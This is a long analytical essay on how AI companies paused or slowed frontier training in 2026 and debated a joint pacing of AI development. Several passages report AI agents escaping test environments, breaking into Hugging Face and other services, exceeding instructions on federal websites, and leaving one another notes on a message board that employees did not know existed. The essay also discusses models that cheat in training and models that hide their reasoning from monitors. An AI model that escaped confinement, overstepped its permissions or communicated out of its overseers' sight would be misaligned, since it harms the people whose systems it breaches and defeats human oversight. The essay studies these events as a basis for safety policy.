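On 30 November, Amodei announced a series of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time." Alignment means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. The company had therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

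This is very close to what the 2023 policy would have required, except that Anthropic did it by choice. In the essay Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but no test or outside body would decide whether it had reached that point.

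Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models) to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company thus had other work for its people during the delay, an option Moltke's staff could not offer the Kaiser.

Anthropic had not yet begun to train the model it delayed until January, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports the decision as a pause in releasing a model. Amodei described restrictions on existing models separately. Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models until it improved the software that detects misuse, and it had limited its own employees' use of another.

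Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, one of the laws he proposes.

### How many delays a lead allows

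Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table shows how many six-week delays a company could take before a rival caught up, if the rival never paused and the company lost a full six weeks of progress each time.

| Lead | Six-week delays it covers | Weeks of lead left |
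|---|---|---|
| 2 months (about 9 weeks) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 months (about 17 weeks) | 2 | 5 |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 4 | 2 |
| 12 months (52 weeks) | 8 | 4 |

A company acting alone could therefore delay this long once or twice before its nearest American rival caught up. If all the American companies stopped together, they could do so four to eight times before Chinese developers caught up. Anthropic's commitment in the appendix on competitors would end much sooner, because the company promises to wait only while it has a significant lead. With a three-month lead, it would be committed to at most about two delays of this length.

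A delay may set Anthropic back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep improving their methods and training finished models further while pretraining waits. If only half of the progress stops, each delay sets the company back three weeks, and it would take four delays to use up a three-month lead. Anthropic also keeps its lead if rivals stop for similar periods, and RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn.

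Faster progress, by contrast, shortens the time a rival needs to catch up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a rival's progress also doubled in speed, it could cover a 12-week gap in six weeks, and a single delay would use up the whole lead.

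Amodei's dates are also imprecise. A run delayed from 20 November to 1 January is six weeks late, but one delayed from 1 November to 31 January is 13 weeks late, which would erase a company's three-month lead.

The 14-day wait delays research much less, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, it would do 14 days of the old model's work in about 12.7 days, so the company loses a little over a day. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses a week. The rule therefore causes little delay today and would cause more as recursive self-improvement took hold, which is when a speed limit would be most useful. Even then it could not stop the process. If a company produced a new generation every 90 days, the rule would lengthen that cycle to at most 104 days.

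### Stopping before the start

Anthropic delayed its run when delay was easiest. It had no half-trained model that would need storing and would look dated by the time work resumed. It could use the chips for customers or other models in the meantime. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would have cost about $126 million. Releasing a model six weeks late would cost nearly $780 million if that model raised revenue by a tenth.

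In 1914, too, the successful halts mostly came before anything had moved. The Tsar stopped his general mobilization while the telegrams were still in one office, and the Kaiser held back most of a division that had not yet crossed into Luxembourg. Stopping before training starts also serves Anthropic's stated purpose of preventing theft of the weights, because there are not yet any weights to steal.

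The drawback is that a company knows least about a model before training it. Engineers can forecast a model's general strength, but they can't test for a particular dangerous ability until the model is at least partly trained. Anthropic postponed its run because of weaknesses it already knew about. If a test in March shows that the half-trained model can do something alarming, the company will face a harder decision, because it will have spent more money and be closer to having a product. Its willingness to delay the start is only modest evidence of what it would decide then.

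### A promise against a delay

Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing," suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception, and that the company would lose trust for a very small gain.

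How strongly the delay shows that Anthropic would sacrifice something for safety depends on how much it gave up by delaying. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would make such a sacrifice. A company that would might have a 60 percent chance of announcing a delay like this one, while a company that only wanted to look good might have a 20 percent chance. The announcement should then raise the observer's confidence that Anthropic would make a sacrifice to 75 percent. If the training run would have been delayed anyway, a company that only wanted to look good would be much more likely to announce the delay, perhaps with a 50 percent chance, and the observer's confidence should rise only to about 55 percent.

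The 2023 promise similarly required no sacrifice until a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. A delay that sets a company back is better evidence of what its leaders want, but it doesn't bind them. Anthropic is as free to start the next run on time as it was before. A promise is useful mainly if the leaders' wishes change, and Anthropic's failed in that case because the company could rewrite it.

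Investors do not seem to have thought the delay would hurt Anthropic much. ABC News reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. Other news may have moved them, but a chief executive who wanted to delay another run would have little reason to fear the market's reaction. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but that does not show whether the company would stop voluntarily.

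Authority inside the company is fairly clear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether the risks are acceptable. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve. But the same two officials propose changes to the policy, and the board can approve those changes after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

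Amodei knows much more about his training runs than the Kaiser knew about his railways, but that may not last. Anthropic warns in its November filing that as Claude does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes," and people may find those processes hard to understand or control. The central records of development work are meant to prevent this.

A rival cannot check any of this from outside. Anthropic disclosed the delay only on the last day of the month in which the run was due to start. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would be well placed to confirm when pretraining begins, if Anthropic let them publish the date.

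## OpenAI: the training pauses of July to October 2026

Anthropic delayed a run that had not yet started. OpenAI faced a harder task a few months earlier, when it twice stopped work already under way. Each time, its models had got out of the closed environments in which it trained or tested them, and it resumed much of the work within weeks.

### Three halts after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled test. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI responded with three different halts, which it described in its statement of 18 August.

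OpenAI first stopped researchers from running frontier models in the research clusters if the job could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code. It then went through the jobs one by one, letting some resume under new rules and changing others first. This took far longer than the original stop. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, the company's next model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

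OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including Astra. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environment, attack it to find weak points, and extend the monitoring.

In the third halt, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for a later model, and gave no date for resuming it. It first wanted to confirm in smaller runs that the safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended.

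Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The table includes the pause that followed in September.

| What stopped | When | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From July | Each job meets new security rules | Resumed job by job; many Astra jobs still stopped on 18 August |
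| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Stronger research environment and wider monitoring | Resumed |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Unclear |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Late September to 1 October | Confirmed fixes and further simulated attacks | Resumed, except for the model involved |

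OpenAI's statement does not name the person who ordered the August pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended it in an interview, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on it, so the company's leaders clearly supported it.

### Did a threshold stop the work, or an accident?

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Forlini, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. On paper, therefore, a threshold set in advance should have stopped the work.

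The dates suggest that OpenAI stopped because of the accident, before it reached its finding about Astra. That finding came on 7 August, but OpenAI had stopped the research jobs immediately after the break-in. The two-week pause had apparently ended by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, at least three days before the finding. OpenAI's researchers may already have suspected what Astra could do, but they could see that something had gone badly wrong without referring to a threshold.

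The finding did lead to further restrictions. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only in reinforcement learning and testing. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and jobs that did not meet them stayed on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. So the threshold probably widened and prolonged a halt that the accident had started.

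OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on preliminary evidence rather than waiting for a firm result. But it allowed some Astra training to continue where the new rules were already in place. OpenAI could argue that those jobs already had the extra safeguards that the pause was supposed to give it time to add. Someone who had read the framework as a promise to stop all development at "Critical" would still have been disappointed.

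OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the August statement. The company had a good reason, since it wanted the framework to deal better with dangers during training as well as after release. But the rewrite came just as the old wording began to matter, as some of Anthropic's revisions had.

The "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI's framework called for a pause, would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra, the first model rated "Critical," had no part in the attack, so the models that carried it out were below the threshold. The threshold is based on how capable a model is at hacking, but the accident also depended on whether the models stayed within their instructions and how well OpenAI had confined them. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter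 thezvi, that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment."

By early September OpenAI had introduced the finished model as GPT-6 Astra, which Outlook Business describes as a significant advance in cybersecurity ability. The "Critical" finding delayed the model by at most about a month.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. The suspension did not cover less capable models.

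Some press reports linked this pause to other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI disclosed those incidents hours before the pause. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's own incident report attributes the pause to the escape of 20 September. The disclosures may have affected the timing, since they had put the company under pressure that day.

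OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to have to pause again. According to TechSpot, the company first had to confirm that its fixes worked and complete another round of simulated attacks. These conditions are easier to check than confidence, but OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met them.

For the simulated attacks, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found a serious weakness in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use, and its developers released a corrected version. Some of OpenAI's models therefore did useful work during the halt.

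Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models restarted, and that OpenAI now barred internet access during frontier training. The pause lasted six days counting from the announcement, and would have lasted 11 days if OpenAI had stopped everything as soon as the model escaped.

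OpenAI did not resume training the model that escaped, and instead planned a new run with improvements to alignment. Resuming from a checkpoint could have saved much of the earlier work, but the saved model might have kept whatever tendency had led it to try to escape. OpenAI was thus willing to write off money it had already spent. This is only modest evidence that it would abandon a major product, because the escaped model was a research model and may have been relatively cheap to replace.

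### An alarm that worked and a switch that failed

In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should also have shut the run down automatically but did not, and an employee ended the run manually about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI had become much better at noticing trouble. Before the July break-in, its agents had left one another notes for months on a message board that employees did not know existed. The company had mainly monitored the jobs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring."

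The August rules also clarified who could stop a run. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, someone should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. The employee who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked.

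In Berlin and St. Petersburg in 1914, only the monarch could order a halt. At OpenAI, staff on duty can end a single run without waiting for Altman, which is better in an emergency. But they can only stop what they know about. OpenAI's monitors check both the models' written reasoning and their actions, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real aims. Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

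### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no total. Forlini cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. At its autumn rate of revenue, OpenAI would take in $15 million in less than three hours. Leaving a large cluster idle for two weeks would cost tens of millions of dollars, but OpenAI kept some of its machines busy with smaller runs. Altman said the company had also moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

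The monitoring may eventually delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If a ten-week training run consisted entirely of this kind of computing, and the company had no spare chips, the run would take 12 weeks, and OpenAI would lose as much time on each such run as it did in the August pause. The real delay should be smaller, because running the model is only part of the work in reinforcement learning.

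The two pauses together lasted between 20 and 25 days, but OpenAI probably lost little ground to its closest rival. It continued other research, and Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents of its own. If all of a company's progress had stopped for 20 to 25 days while its rivals carried on, it would have lost about a quarter of a three-month lead.

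Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them particular reason to avoid bad news at the time. A pause could have worried investors about delays, but after a widely publicized break-in, carrying on as before might have worried them more. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so the pauses did not keep new products off the market for long.

### Short, partial and self-policed

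Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, thought the August pause was far from enough. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge of their civilization "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause." He wanted governments to halt the creation of superhuman autonomous systems and redirect AI development toward tools people can control.

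Aguirre and OpenAI disagree about what a pause is for. OpenAI stopped to repair its safeguards and then continue, so a pause that outlasted the repairs would not have served its purpose. Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, though they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

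The August repairs were not enough even for that purpose, since another model escaped less than five weeks after OpenAI announced them. The work was not wasted, because OpenAI detected the September escape quickly and it did far less damage than the July one. The company had judged its research environment safe enough to resume reinforcement learning, but it soon had to stop again.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

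No government ordered either pause or decided when it should end. In the week of the second pause, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," according to Condon. Pachocki has argued that AI companies cannot deal with the risks alone and need common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments.

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for future training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case," a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI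 as they are in those fields.

Under this rule, people who wanted to continue a run would have to justify doing so, whereas in July and September OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong. The rule would not depend on anyone having predicted the right danger and set a threshold for it. However, a company that writes and approves its own safety cases could still accept weak ones. OpenAI resumed training three days after it published the proposal.

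### A restart that nobody saw

OpenAI announced the September pause while it was in progress but did not disclose the restart until 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. A rival that had stopped in response could have spent those three weeks waiting while OpenAI trained. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead, but other companies would have good reason to ask it to promise prompt notice of a restart before they match its next pause.

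Anthropic's summer pause was even harder to see, because the company revealed it only afterwards. For part of the summer, both companies may have been holding back some training without either being able to count on the other to do the same.

It is also unclear what happened to OpenAI's largest planned run. TechSpot wrote on 27 September that OpenAI had put it on hold in August. The restart on 1 October covered reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models, but Reuters' report does not mention this run. OpenAI may have started it then, replaced it with another or kept it on hold. This was the only halt begun that summer that could have lasted for months, and a rival would have had the most reason to want to know how it ended.

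## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together

While OpenAI and Anthropic were each pausing training independently, their leaders were publicly asking for a way to slow down together. In June they wanted the option of a joint pause, and by December they were arguing about how to measure when one should begin.

### From a call for an option to a 14-day wait

Anthropic opened the discussion on 4 June with *When AI builds itself*, a paper on how much of the company's development work its models had taken over. People still chose which problems to work on, but Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May. In a test of speeding up a small training program, Anthropic's best model achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

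Saanya Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* says Anthropic wanted companies and countries to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, with a way to verify that they had. The company promised only to bring governments, researchers and rivals together to find out whether this could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, one of the critics, dismissed the subject as a "hype train" that the big companies were all boarding.

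In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called for the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not yet call for anyone to slow down, and signing it committed them to nothing. But the signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is the kind of reassurance rivals in a stag hunt need. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

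By early September, Pachocki hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers had shared safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

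Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay the same day. The heads of four rival developers had now publicly agreed that pacing was desirable, but the endorsements did not oblige anyone to delay a model.

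OpenAI followed on 21 September with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. The paper also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, although the July signatories had wanted tools for pacing this kind of work.

Both companies published again on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Writing for OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

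| Date (2026) | From | Main request | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | A verifiable option to slow or pause together | To convene talks |
| July | 1,171 employees | American support for developing pacing tools | None |
| 12 September | Amodei | Evaluators, then limits among democracies, then global talks | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| 30 November | Amodei | A law with five elements | A 14-day wait at Anthropic, as an experiment |
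| 30 November | OpenAI | Shared limits on superintelligence | Never to build it in a way that gives up human control |

OpenAI's promise sounds the most sweeping. Altman and Brockman wrote in an essay that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But the essay names no outside body to decide when a model threatens that control. The limits could also loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called the essay a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits."

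Amodei's commitment is much smaller, but an evaluator inside Anthropic could check whether the company had kept it.

### The proposed speed limit

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and he does not want to forbid that. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors, one after another, without people intervening or understanding what was happening.

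He proposes a waiting period to keep companies away from that extreme. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could later extend the wait substantially. The waiting period itself would not stop the company from selling the model.

Anthropic released leading models in June and August, so a 90-day wait would often leave its researchers working with the previous generation. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the company back by 30 to 45 days.

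Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period, it would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

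These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low. The others may be too high, because he assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it covered only models with "significantly" greater capabilities, a company could advance in steps too small to trigger it.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would provide less than half a year. To gain a year or two, an agency would have to make the wait much longer, or other limits would have to add the remaining time.

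The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so the waits would total at most 84 days. Lifland agrees that 14 days is too short but values the practice Anthropic would get in following such a rule.

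### What should a limit measure?

Many laws and proposals for AI measure a model by the computing power used to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, count a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed less than that. Better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than additional computing. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not try to slow down.

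A cap on the size of each training run would therefore miss much of the progress. But Kaplan also says computing may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A cap on all the computing a company uses for research could still slow that research down. Lifland prefers this kind of limit, and Dean and Larsen's plan to move chips from research to customers would have a similar effect.

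Two weeks earlier, Pachocki (2026) had suggested that developers set common limits using a different measure, pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely answers. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

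Under his proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. Loss has some advantages for setting such limits. It summarizes broad ability in one number and, unlike scores on ordinary tests, does not reach a maximum. Engineers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is safer.

The disadvantage is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"), gives figures from Kaplan's paper that show how much this can leave out. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

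| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator watching only this number would have seen almost no progress while OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step.

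Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate loss once it became a limit. They could make it look worse without harming the finished product by changing the last stage of pretraining or testing the model on oddly formatted text. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing by raising it. But a company could only score worse on a broad capability index by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

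His most important objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which "may be a more dangerous path." Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to cheat. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

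Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan replies that stronger pretraining can improve the monitoring models too.

Pachocki's proposed common limits would combine loss with other measurements, as Kaplan himself notes in his summary. The two men therefore agree more than their essays suggest, although Kaplan gives much more weight to what a finished model can do. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

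They also lack a common scale. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and the 0.761 of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra do not show which company is ahead. The companies also divide text into pieces differently, which changes the result. An outside tester could give every model the same text, but the text would have to stay out of all the companies' training data, and the tester would need access to their unreleased models. Scores on the capability index are also hard to compare, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

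Even how much AI seems to have sped up depends on the measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much. An agreement to return to the pace of 2025 would therefore require a drastic slowdown if the companies measured pace by loss, and a fairly mild one if they used capability scores.

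An AI company's rivals would have to trust its own figures to know whether it had crossed a loss of 0.7, whereas other powers in 1914 could have seen an army go past Belgrade. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that outside checks appear in Kaplan's paper but in neither of OpenAI's November essays. OpenAI has separately committed to embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm the figures.

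### Regulatory capture, competition law and China

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself and keep out competitors. He dared them to slow down without the government.

The suspicion is reasonable, since testing and resident evaluators would burden a small developer more than Anthropic. But parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain this way. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz. An industry writing rules for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic has also argued since June for lowering the threshold in AI laws to 10^25 operations, which would cover more of its competitors but also more of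 its own models.

Sacks's dare is harder to answer. The companies had already taken some steps alone, including the summer pauses, and Pachocki published data that he said gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. But Anthropic chose a 14-day wait when nothing prevented it from adopting the 60 days that Amodei wants to make law. Its request for a law may still be sincere, since a company in a stag hunt would accept 60 days if its rivals did, but not alone. It may equally be asking for a law that it doubts will pass.

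The companies could not simply agree on 60 days among themselves, either. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He did not name competition law, but it is an obvious obstacle. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Publishing loss curves or letting in evaluators is easier to defend, because each company can do it on its own. Sacks's challenge is therefore stronger against the companies' individual choices than against their request for help with a joint slowdown.

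The most common objection to that request is that China would catch up. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress and has called for keeping export controls on advanced chips. This is a good argument for a slowdown of a few months, but it cannot easily justify the extra year or two he hoped for in September, since he puts the American lead at only 6 to 12 months.

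Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same problem. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, and that only an agreement with China could provide that time. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan accounts for Chinese competition more fully than a purely domestic slowdown does, but the American government would have to stop research first.

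Customers may also be alarmed, both by the prospect of slower improvement and by a chief executive saying that models like his could soon take over the internet. The proposed waiting period would barely affect most of them, since they could buy a new model while its developer waited to use it for research. A capability limit such as OpenAI's could affect them more, because it might keep a better model off the market.

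### What the companies built in the meantime

OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra by early September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month. By the end of November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were out. These releases did not break any promise, because Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast.

In Anthropic's own scores, Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 gained 4.8 points over Fable 5.1. These scores do not show the company's public models improving in smaller steps, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

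According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Anthropic was therefore withholding a substantially stronger model than any it sold, which protects the public from its misuse. But Anthropic's staff were already using the November model. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, withholding a model from customers does little to reduce that danger while the company's own researchers can use it.

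OpenAI also had a stronger model in reserve in November, with a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects the next important range of capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, perhaps as soon as 2027. At the rate METR's researchers calculated for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, which would be between February and March 2027. At the older rate, OpenAI would not reach that range until 2028 or 2029. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point," but the companies had not yet agreed on one.

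## Governments as the brake: the June 2026 order, the White House accord and talks with China

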